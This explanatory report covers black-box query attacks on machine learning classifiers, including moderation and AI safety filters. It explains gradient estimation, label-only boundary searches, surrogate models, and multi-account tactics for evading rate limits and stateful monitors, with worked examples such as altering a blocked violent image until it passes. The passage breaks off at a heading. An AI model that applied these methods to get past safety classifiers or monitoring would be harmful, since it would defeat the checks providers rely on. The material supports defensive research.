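# Automated Attacks on Machine Learning Classifiers Using Cloud Computing

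## How a remote classifier is probed and what rented computing adds

A machine learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into categories. Spam filters, malware detectors and image moderation systems are classifiers, and so are the safety filters that screen the inputs and outputs of language models. Many classifiers run on a company's servers and respond to anyone who sends them an input. An attacker can write a program that sends thousands of inputs and uses the answers either to find an input that the classifier gets wrong or to build a copy of the classifier. Attackers run these programs using cloud computing, which is the renting of computers over the internet, and the classifiers they attack usually run on rented computers too.

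Suppose someone uploads a frame from a war film to a photo-sharing site that bans violent pictures, and the site blocks it. The uploader crops the frame a little and tries again, then brightens it, then alters some pixels by amounts too small to see. The site blocks most of these versions too, but eventually one passes that still looks like the same picture to a human viewer.

The site may not have built its own classifier. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers one to other companies. A program sends in a text or an image and receives a true-or-false field, "flagged", and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as violence or self-harm. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service is free within a rate limit, which is a cap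 on the queries that one account may send in a given time.

Suppose that the site blocks every image x whose violence score s(x) is t or more. The images that score exactly t form the decision boundary. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per colour value, so a photograph of a million pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, lies in a space of three million dimensions. The blocked frame is on one side of the boundary, and the uploader wants a point on the other side that is close enough to the frame that people still see the same scene. The site chooses t, but the shape of the boundary comes from the model's training and can change without notice to the uploader. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies which rely on the scores may need recalibration.

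### Queries and answers

A query is one input sent to a classifier, together with the answer that comes back. The uploader in the example has black-box access, and so can learn about the classifier only from its answers. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate which change to the image lowers the score fastest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place various grey-box attacks in between, such as those by an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interfaces provided for normal use.

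How much a black-box attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. With score-based access, the answer includes numerical confidence scores. OpenAI's service returns such scores, and so does a competing one from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's developer reference page *ModerationLabel* specifies a confidence between 0 and 100 for each label, and by default the service leaves out labels below 50. If a score drops from 0.83 to 0.79, the uploader knows that the last change went in the right direction. With label-only access, which researchers also call "decision-based" or "hard-label", the answer is just the final decision, so the attacker sees no sign of progress until that decision changes. Users of a photo-sharing site normally have label-only access, even if the site itself receives scores from the service behind it.

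*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) defines a flagged query as one that the classifier marks as bad, whether or not the classifier is right. A photograph of a puppy counts as flagged if the classifier mistakes it for something offensive, and a violent picture that the classifier misses does not. An ordinary upload has almost no consequences for the user, but a flagged one can lead the site to slow, suspend or close the account, or block its network address. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of how researchers model such attacks, adds that a flagged query may also bring in a human reviewer. Two attacks with the same number of queries can therefore have very different consequences for the attacker, depending on how many of those queries the classifier flags.

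### Evasion and model extraction

What the uploader is attempting is evasion: finding an input that the classifier should block but allows, or that it otherwise misclassifies. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual definition. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier assigns to the original image x, and let d measure the distance between two images. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

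d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ε is small enough that the true content of the picture should not have changed. Outside images the first condition takes other forms. An altered piece of malware still has to run, and an altered spam message still has to carry its offer, so not every small change is open to the attacker.

The standard measure of an evasion attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which it succeeds within its budget. An attacker who gets 40 of 100 blocked images past the classifier, with up to 1,000 queries for each, has a success rate of 40% at that budget. The same method may do better with 10,000 queries per image, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

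Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. An extractor wants a large, varied collection of typical answers rather than wrong ones, so the queries range over the whole subject. An evader needs only one wrong answer about one picture, so the queries stay close to that image. In the NIST taxonomy, evasion violates a system's integrity, since the system stops doing its job, while extraction breaches privacy, in the sense that it leaks something the owner meant to keep confidential.

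Model extraction is commonly called distillation when the target is a language model. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, describes it as collecting a model's answers to many well-chosen prompts and training a smaller model to imitate them. Developers also distill their own models for legitimate reasons. Distillation is an attack when the owner of the copied model has not agreed to it.

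Extraction can also lead to evasion. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. An attacker with a good copy of the classifier can study it in private, with white-box access, and look for inputs that the original may also get wrong.

### What rented computing adds

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) gives the definition that most later documents repeat. Customers obtain computing capacity automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider. Capacity grows and shrinks with demand so quickly that it often appears unlimited to the customer, a property called elasticity. The provider meters what each customer uses and typically charges by use. Billing increments have become small, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Pricing* lists one-second increments with a 60-second minimum. At a fixed hourly price, a hundred machines for one hour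 cost the same as one machine for a hundred hours, so a renter can get the same amount of computing sooner without paying more, while an owner would have to wait or buy more computers.

An attacker can use rented computing to send queries in parallel, to train private surrogate models and run searches on them, and to operate many accounts and network addresses. Each use faces different obstacles, and a defence against one may have no effect on another.

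Sending queries in parallel saves time. If a classifier takes half a second to answer, 100,000 queries sent one at a time take about 14 hours, while a hundred machines sharing the work take a little over eight minutes. The gain is smaller for a single evasion attack, which has to proceed partly in sequence because each new image depends on earlier answers. Attacks on many images at once are easier to divide among machines, as is extraction, where the attacker can write most of the queries in advance. Sending a query takes very little computing power because the classifier runs on the provider's machines, so attackers are usually limited by permission to send queries rather than by a shortage of rented machines.

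A surrogate model is a model that the attacker trains or runs privately as a stand-in for the target. The attacker has its weights, can test as many inputs on it as the rented machines allow, and then sends only the most promising ones to the real classifier. This works to the extent that inputs which fool one model also fool another, a property known as transferability. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's own answers, and others train it without querying the target at all. Either way, the work can require a lot of computing. MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *AI Development Workspaces* notes that attackers may need one or many GPUs, the processors on which most machine learning runs, and that cloud services are an efficient way to set them up for a short time. The target's owner does not see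 this computation. Chen and colleagues accordingly exclude "zero-query" attacks from what their defence can detect, because it works by monitoring queries and these attacks make none.

Providers apply their limits and bans to accounts and addresses, so an attacker who has hit a limit or lost an account wants more of both. Rented servers come with their own network addresses. *Acquire Infrastructure*, an entry in MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' methods, also mentions free trial periods and residential proxy services, which route traffic through home connections so that it blends in with other users' traffic. Opening accounts can take more than renting machines. Chen and colleagues assume that for each new account the attacker must obtain something such as a valid credit card or phone number, and they judge a defence by how many accounts it forces the attacker to open.

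The target usually runs in a cloud too, which removes an accidental protection that older systems had. A classifier on a single server slows down when queries flood in, and this slows the attacker too. A model-hosting service can add machines instead. AWS's *Automatic scaling of Amazon SageMaker AI models* describes a service that adds them as the workload increases and removes them as it falls. Probing adds to the workload just as ordinary use does, so without a cap the capacity grows to meet the attack, and someone has to pay for the extra machines. The provider therefore has to decide whether to limit queries. Google Cloud, for example, allows 1,800 requests a minute to its image analysis service by default and lets customers apply for more. The reasons it gives are fairness among customers and protection against overload, not security. The cap applies to each "project", the unit in which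 customers organise their use, and activity in one project does not count against another's quota.

### Limiting volume and recognising probing

A defender can limit how many queries anyone can send, and can also recognise probing and act on it. Vassilev and colleagues name both as ways to hinder model extraction, but warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them.

A provider can limit the number of queries without analyzing their contents, and the limit applies as soon as it is switched on. It also restricts legitimate customers, such as those with a million photographs to sort. Setting the limit high enough to avoid driving some of them away still lets a patient attacker send many queries.

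Defences that try to recognise an attack can be stateless or stateful. A stateless defence judges each query alone. This makes evasion hard to stop, because the attacker is searching for an image that looks harmless to the classifier on its own. A stateful defence also uses earlier queries. The twentieth near-copy of a war-film frame may be unremarkable alone, but it stands out beside the other nineteen. Searches that move in small steps tend to produce such near-copies, and *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a detector based on this observation. Keeping a history takes storage and reduces the privacy of the people whose pictures the provider retains.

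Chen and colleagues introduced the distinction with a separate history for each account in mind. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses "stateful" more broadly, for a monitor that also compares each new request with other accounts' traffic.

The wider meaning addresses a weakness shared by volume limits and per-account histories, which an actor can evade by using several accounts. Linkage is the defender's ability to tell that those accounts belong to one actor. Khilar lists network, payment and device metadata as what providers try first. For example, two accounts may pay with the same card. If linkage fails, an actor with twenty accounts has twenty quotas and can submit one of the twenty near-copies of the frame from each account, so that no history contains more than one of them.

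In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. An attacker with only black-box access can do this, because someone can read a full description of a detector without seeing the classifier's weights. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is an easy test, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks.

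The remaining term is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate queries or users that a detector wrongly flags. Here a false positive means that the detector mistakes a customer for an attacker, which is separate from an error by the classifier itself, such as a moderation model flagging a picture of a puppy. The rate per user can be much higher than the rate per query. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags one legitimate query in a thousand, independently of the others. A customer who sends a thousand queries then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. If one alarm is enough for a ban, the detector will ban most legitimate customers who send that many queries.

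### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can establish how many queries a certain kind of search needs, or what no monitor could detect, for systems that meet its assumptions. Laboratory experiments measure how attacks and defences perform under controlled conditions, often on public datasets and without a provider that could close the attacker's account. Tests against a live service show whether an attack works despite a real company's limits and monitoring, though only for that service at that time. Providers' rules and surveys show which limits companies announce and how common they are, but not how well they work. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of what attackers actually do, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

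## Theory: how many queries an attack needs and what it costs

A theory of evasion has to account for both how much an attacker must change the message they wanted to send and how many queries they need to find a version that passes the spam filter. The amount of change matters because an empty email would pass the filter but wouldn't sell anything.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put both into one definition. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek assumed label-only access instead. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can ask about any others. The attacker also has an ideal message m, the one with the best sales pitch, and a cost function for departing from it. If a message has n features, such as how often each word occurs, then

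cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − m₁| + c₂|x₂ − m₂| + … + cₙ|xₙ − mₙ|,

where cᵢ is the harm done by changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name costs more than removing most other words. This cost is the lost value of the message, and the money spent on queries is a separate matter.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable by an adversary if some method always finds the lowest-cost message that the filter allows, and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. They also define a weaker version, in which the attacker accepts a cost of up to k times the minimum. If n is the number of features, doubling n quadruples the number of queries for a method that needs n² queries, but squares it for one that needs 2ⁿ.

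Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Lowd and Meek describe a filter with yes-or-no features that allows only two messages. An attacker who starts with the one less useful to them can find the other only by trying combinations of features, and 40 features have about a trillion combinations.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold. Lowering feature A by one unit removes 3 points at a cost of 2 to the attacker, while lowering feature B by one unit removes 2 points at a cost of 1. Reaching the threshold costs 4 using A alone and 3 using B alone, and no combination costs less than 3. The attacker only has to find the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost and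 change it far enough.

To find the weights, the attacker changes the blocked message into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the classifier's answer flips. This takes at most n queries and produces two messages, one on each side of the decision boundary. Starting from a point close to the boundary, the attacker then measures how far each other feature has to move before the answer flips again. This distance is shorter for features with larger weights.

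Each measurement is a binary search. If the classifier's answer flips between 0 and 1, the attacker tries 0.5, then the middle of whichever half contains the flip, and so on. Every query halves the interval, so finding the flip to a precision of δ takes about log₂(1/δ) queries. For δ = 0.001 that is 10 queries per feature, or about 1,000 for 100 features. Making δ a thousand times smaller only doubles these numbers. The number of features matters more. A photograph with three million colour values would take about 30 million queries by this method.

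Score-based access would make the binary searches unnecessary. If the filter returned the exact weighted total, changing one feature by one unit would reveal its weight in a single query, so 101 queries could replace the 1,000.

Lowd and Meek proved that this approach gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost in polynomially many queries if the features can vary continuously. Many filters record only whether a word is present, so there are no intermediate values to search. For these filters, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the answer is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. But if all word changes cost the same, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can still use a simple procedure to find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The procedure starts from an allowed message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing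 two with one, as long as the filter still lets the result through.

Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this procedure on two linear filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker knew only some of the filters' 290,000 features. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the attacks ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that mattered, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that someone who knew about spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

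### Classifiers with a convex class

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to every classifier for which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex set. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal traffic and block everything outside it.

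When the blocked set is convex, the attacker picks a cost C and tests the messages that reach it by changing a single feature. There are 2n of these, since each of the n features can go up or down. If the filter blocks them all, convexity implies that it blocks everything of cost C or less, so the attacker tries a higher cost. If one gets through, the attacker tries a lower cost. Ten rounds narrow a 26,000-fold uncertainty about the minimum cost to 1%, which takes at most 2,000 queries with 100 features. Nelson and colleagues also give an ordering that needs fewer queries, and prove that every method needs at least n queries in the worst case.

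Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries. The attacker avoids this by searching for only one good evasion.

An attack can be too expensive even when the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially. When the allowed set is the convex one, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs a number of queries that grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, which is about ten billion queries for 100 features.

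The way the attacker measures change also matters. Nelson and colleagues considered ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, in place of the weighted sum. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker wants to be within a factor k of the smallest possible change, any method needs at least

(k² / (k² − 1))^((n−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and k = 1.1, that is about 2 × 10³⁷. For k = 2 it is 1.3 million. An attacker who accepts a change more than ten times the minimum can go back to testing single-feature changes, and the obstacle disappears. A defender can therefore rely on such a bound only if the attacker needs a nearly minimal change. A spammer may not care about that, while someone altering a photograph has to keep it recognisable.

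The convex search needs few queries, but the filter can block nearly all of them. The attacker stops each round as soon as one message passes, so a round contains at most one allowed query. If the search uses all 2,000 queries in its ten rounds, the filter blocks at least 1,990 of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their queries make the attacker's intentions easy to infer, but they set this aside to analyse the worst case. For the same reason, they let the attacker query any point in the feature space. A real spammer has to write an email that produces the desired features, which is often difficult.

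### What nobody has proved for deep networks

In a deep network, neither the set of blocked inputs nor the set of allowed inputs has to be convex, so the guarantees for convex classes do not apply. No polynomial guarantee could cover every network, because a small one can compute the rule that allows exactly two messages, and finding the one with the lower adversarial cost would be as hard as before. Networks trained on real data are presumably less contrived, but proving a guarantee for them would require specifying what distinguishes them.

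Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to do half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier completely. Their attacker knows the learning method and the kind of data, but not the training examples. If any single plan for altering inputs works against at most one in a million of the classifiers that training could have produced, the attacker needs about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 queries, because it has to choose among many plans and each yes-or-no answer at best halves the possibilities. Renting more machines cannot reduce this number, because the proof already assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power.

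Głuch and Urbanke apply the argument to two artificial tasks. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, the number of queries an attack needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples. For a simple type of neural network, it grows with the number of dimensions. They suspect that neural networks in general may be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers. Neither bound applies to a deep network trained on photographs.

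Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) note in *Contract And Conquer* that black-box attacks on neural networks generally have no guarantee of success, and they prove one for an attack that uses a surrogate model. The attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds if the surrogate meets certain conditions, including that it gives the target's answer, by some margin, on every input in its training set. Chistyakova and Pautov consider these assumptions mild. The guarantee still depends on how well the surrogate's training goes, so nobody can calculate a query count from the target's design alone, and the useful numbers for deep networks come from experiments.

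### From queries to money

Lowd and Meek minimised the change to the message and required only that the number of queries be polynomial. In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) instead fixed the largest change that the attacker would accept and minimised the number of queries. They pointed out that a spammer tests a message by sending it, and that each test may ruin the account that sends it. Their workshop abstract gives two reasons to limit queries: each one risks detection, and the attacker pays the service for it.

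Suya and colleagues tested their attack on a public collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 55 numerical features. The attacker could see the classifier's scores. After each query, the attacker's computer fitted a statistical model to all the scores so far and used it to choose the next message. Against a small neural network, with a tight limit on how much a message could be changed, the attack took an average of 16 queries, compared with more than 400 for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, and Suya and colleagues were unsure whether the method would work for images, which have far more dimensions. But the experiment shows how an attacker can replace queries with computation on their own machine.

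Suya and colleagues did not put prices on queries or accounts. A simple model can do so:

total cost = (price per query × queries) + (price per account × accounts) + rented computing

accounts = flagged queries ÷ flags tolerated per account before a ban

Suppose an attack makes 100,000 queries at $0.001 each, which costs $100. The prices in this example are illustrative, not market prices. Suppose also that the classifier flags half of the queries, as it would in a binary search if the boundary were equally likely to be in either half of each interval. If the provider closes an account at its tenth flag, the attacker needs 50,000 ÷ 10 = 5,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts cost $5,000, fifty times as much as the queries.

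The model assumes that flags limit how many queries an account can make. But in model extraction, most queries can look like ordinary use and may never trigger a flag. In that case, the attacker needs only as many accounts as the rate limit requires. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day per account, 100,000 queries take 100 accounts for one day or ten accounts for ten days.

### Sequential and parallel queries

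At half a second each, 100,000 queries sent one at a time take about 14 hours. Sending 50 at once cuts this to about 17 minutes, but only if no query depends on an earlier answer. In a search where every input depends on the previous answer, the attacker has to send queries one at a time, so the attack still takes about 14 hours.

Most searches can run only partly in parallel. In the convex search of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker can send all 200 queries of a round together, but has to wait for the answers before choosing the next cost. With ten rounds and half a second per answer, the search takes at least five seconds, however many machines the attacker rents. An attacker who sends a whole round at once also can't stop at the first message that passes, so saving time can require extra queries.

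An attacker with 50 targets can run 50 searches in parallel, using one connection per target. Even if each search must send its 2,000 queries one at a time, all 50 finish in 17 minutes, which is as long as one search would take alone.

Rate limits also matter more for faster attacks. Sending 100,000 queries in 17 minutes requires about 6,000 queries a minute. Google Cloud's default limit for image analysis is 1,800 requests a minute, so the attacker would need four projects to keep up that pace, or 56 minutes with one project.

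### Which costs a defender can raise

The provider sets the price of a query, decides how many flags to tolerate, and can make accounts harder to obtain, but it does not control what the attacker pays for rented computing. The table changes the illustrative example in several ways, leaving computing out.

| Case | Query charges | Accounts needed | Account charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100 | 5,000 | $5,000 | $5,100 |
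| Queries cost ten times as much | $1,000 | 5,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Ban at the fifth flag | $100 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| Accounts cost $5 each | $100 | 5,000 | $25,000 | $25,100 |
| Attacker sends twice as many queries but triggers a tenth of the flags | $200 | 500 | $500 | $700 |

Raising the price of queries is a poor defence in this example because it adds 18% to the attacker's total cost while multiplying every legitimate customer's bill by ten. If the service is free, as OpenAI's moderation service is, the attacker pays nothing for queries.

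A stricter ban rule hinders the attacker more, but it also bans more legitimate customers. If the classifier wrongly flags one legitimate query in a thousand, independently of the others, a customer who sends 5,000 queries will collect five flags on average. About 3% of these customers would lose their accounts if the ban came at the tenth flag, and about 56% would if it came at the fifth. The provider could protect customers by letting old flags expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

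Making accounts more expensive does less harm for the same benefit. An ordinary customer faces the extra $4 charge, or the equivalent trouble of verifying a phone number, once, while the attacker faces it 5,000 times. The defence fails if the attacker can avoid the charge, for example by stealing accounts.

Linking accounts can have a similar effect. Suppose the attacker opens accounts in batches of ten, and the provider recognises each batch as one actor and counts its flags together. Ten flags then close ten accounts, so the same attack needs 50,000 accounts instead of 5,000. An attacker who knows this will try to keep the accounts from having anything in common, which also costs money.

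The last row of the table shows the attacker's best response, which cuts the attack's cost by 86%. Doubling the number of queries barely matters if it avoids most of the flags. A defender who looked only at the query count would think the attack had become harder. Researchers have since measured such trade-offs between queries and flags in the laboratory.

### Cheaper computing

Besides surrogate models and private searches, an attacker can pay for AI models that write or select inputs, and the price of using these is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report estimates by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level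 science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates the measured trend from 2023, and coarser evidence extends it back to 2021.

The price decline is steepest for abilities that have only just become available, starting at about 75-fold a year and slowing to less than fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing. If that compares the rates of exponential decline, the price of computing falls only about 1.5-fold a year. An attacker who rents processors to train a surrogate should expect savings closer to that rate, while one who pays for answers from an AI model may see savings closer to the 13-fold figure.

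If the attacker in the original example also spends $1,000 on AI models, the total cost is $6,100. If the price of those models falls 13-fold a year, the same work costs $77 after one year and $6 after two, when the total is about $5,106. Almost all of that is the price of accounts, which cheaper computing does not directly reduce.

The indirect effect could be much larger. After two years, the original $1,000 would buy the attacker 169 times as much AI work, which could be used to test inputs privately on a surrogate model before sending any to the target. If that cut the flags from 50,000 to 5,000, it would save $4,500 in accounts, more than four times the $1,000 spent on AI. Whether extra computation can prevent that many flags depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. The provider can also use cheaper AI, for instance to review flagged queries that were once too expensive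 to examine.

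## Laboratory attacks: how the number of queries fell

Researchers measure how many queries it takes to fool a deep network trained on photographs by experiment, because nobody has proved a number. They usually download a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and attack it on their own machines. In 2017, a difficult attack took millions of queries for a single image, but by 2019 some attacks needed fewer than 100.

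Query counts are comparable only if the attackers had the same task. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "grand piano" for a picture of a bagel, and usually takes many more queries. If a filter can only block or allow, there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

The number of queries also depends on how much the attack may change the image. Researchers scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, then limit either the change to each value or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A limit of 0.05 per value lets every value move by 5% of its range. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, moving all of them that far produces a straight-line distance of about 19. A distance limit of 5 is therefore much stricter than a limit of 0.05 per value.

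### Estimating the gradient from scores

The gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image, showing how fast the score changes as that value rises. A white-box attacker can calculate it, while a black-box attacker who sees scores has to estimate it by changing the image slightly and comparing the scores.

*ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that does this one colour value at a time. If F(x) is the number that the attacker wants to lower, calculated from the scores for image x, then the gradient for value i is approximately

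gᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only value i and h is 0.0001. Each value takes two queries. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. The ZOO attack avoids most of this work by updating only 128 values per round. It also starts with a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to cover the picture, so that there are fewer values to search.

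In an untargeted test on 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% within 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries. A deliberately hard targeted attack, which turned the bagel into a grand piano, first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. ZOO needed many queries, but it was more reliable than the alternative at the time, attacking through a surrogate model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, ZOO succeeded in 97% of targeted attacks, compared with at most 11% for attacks through a surrogate. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) later cut ZOO's average number of queries by at least 93%.

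Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, nudged all the colour values at once instead. Their method, an application of natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient as

g ≈ (1/m) × Σ { [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ } × uᵢ,

where the sum runs over m random directions and σ is the size of the nudge. Each direction uᵢ is a random pattern of changes to the whole image. The fraction measures how steeply the score rises in that direction, and the attacker averages the directions after multiplying each by its steepness.

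Suppose an image has only three colour values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.70), and a violence score of 0.83. The attacker chooses σ = 0.01 and two directions, (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Ilyas and colleagues drew the numbers in each direction from a bell curve, but this example uses 1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

- Nudging the image along the first direction gives a score of 0.84, and nudging it the opposite way gives 0.82. The slope is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.
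- For the second direction, the scores are 0.86 and 0.80, so the slope is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.
- The estimated gradient is half of 1 × (1, 1, −1) + 3 × (1, −1, 1), which is (2, −1, 1).

To lower the score, the attacker moves each value by 0.01 against the sign of its estimate, which gives (0.49, 0.21, 0.69). If the true gradient is (2, −1, 0), which fits all four scores, the violence score falls to 0.80. The estimate for the third value was wrong, but the error did not harm the attack.

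Estimating the gradient in this step took four queries instead of the six needed to measure each value separately. The saving is far larger for a real photograph, because a rough direction is enough to make progress. In targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each value by at most 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded 99.2% of the time with an average of 24,780 queries. On CIFAR-10 the average was 4,910.

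### Random local search

An attacker may not need to estimate a gradient if a rough direction is good enough. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed SimBA, a method that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker picks a random direction, such as a change to one colour value of one pixel, and adds a small step in that direction. If the score for the correct label falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the step instead. If neither lowers the score, the attacker moves on to another direction.

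SimBA picks its directions from a mutually perpendicular set, so no step undoes an earlier one. This also keeps the total change small. After T accepted steps of size 0.2, the distance from the original is 0.2 × √T, which is only 4 after 400 steps.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries. A few difficult images raised the average, and the median was 944. A version that changed broad, smooth patterns instead of single pixels had a median of 582 and needed 36 queries on one image. An attacker who has many pictures and needs only one to pass can abandon the difficult ones, so a defender should consider the easiest images as well as the average.

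*Square Attack* (2019) reduced the counts further. The attacker repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square, keeping the change only if it helps. The squares shrink as the search proceeds, but nearly every colour value stays at the limit of the permitted change throughout. With a limit of 0.05 per value, the average against ResNet-50 was 73 queries and the median was 11. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, with the colours chosen independently, raised the average to 401. Squares may work so well because neural networks for images process small neighbourhoods of pixels together.

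The search starts from a pattern of vertical stripes. The median against another network, VGG-16, was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. The stricter distance limit of 5 raised the average against ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 616.

These networks were trained without any defence. Training on adversarial examples can make a network much harder to fool, at least on simple images. *Square Attack* also reports tests on a network trained this way to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network still classified 88% of the digits correctly after up to a million queries per image, even when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. But its robustness depended on how the change was measured. With a distance limit of 2.5 instead, it classified only 2.4% correctly after 10,000 queries per image. A white-box attack had left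 36% correct, because the network's gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses. A black-box search that doesn't use gradients can therefore find errors that a white-box attack misses.

### Following the boundary with labels only

The methods above need scores to show whether a small change has helped. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, needs only the label. It starts with a different picture that the classifier already gives a wrong label, makes random changes that bring it closer to the original photograph, and keeps those that leave the label wrong. The picture gradually comes to look like the original while staying on the far side of the decision boundary.

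Guo and colleagues list an average of 123,407 queries for Boundary Attack on ImageNet, with an average final distance of 6. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) attribute part of this inefficiency to Boundary Attack discarding every change that lands on the wrong side of the boundary, even though those changes also help locate it.

Their method, HopSkipJump, repeats three steps. The attacker first uses a binary search between the original and the current picture to find a point on the boundary. Next, the attacker tries many small random changes around this point and estimates the direction of the allowed side as

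g ≈ (1/B) × Σ φᵢuᵢ,

where B is the number of changes, uᵢ is the direction of each one, and φᵢ is 1 if the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. Finally, the attacker takes a larger step in the estimated direction and returns to the first step.

Suppose the image with three colour values lies on the boundary. Nudging it along either of the two directions raises its violence score, so the filter blocks both versions. The estimate is half of −1 × (1, 1, −1) − 1 × (1, −1, 1), which is (−1, 0, 0). The attacker has learned to lower the first value but nothing about the second. With scores, the attacker could tell that one slope was three times as steep as the other, but the labels are the same for both. Testing more directions can make up for the missing information, but each requires another query.

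In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach a median distance of 10, and Boundary Attack needed 4,555. The Boundary Attack figure is far below 123,407 partly because a distance of 10 is easier to reach than a distance of 6. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that HopSkipJump also did better than Boundary Attack against several defended MNIST classifiers with the same number of queries.

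RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) needed even fewer queries. It tries only patterns that raise or lower each colour value by the same amount, and changes them one rectangular block at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 328 queries to reach a change of about 0.03 per value.

### What hiding the scores costs the attacker

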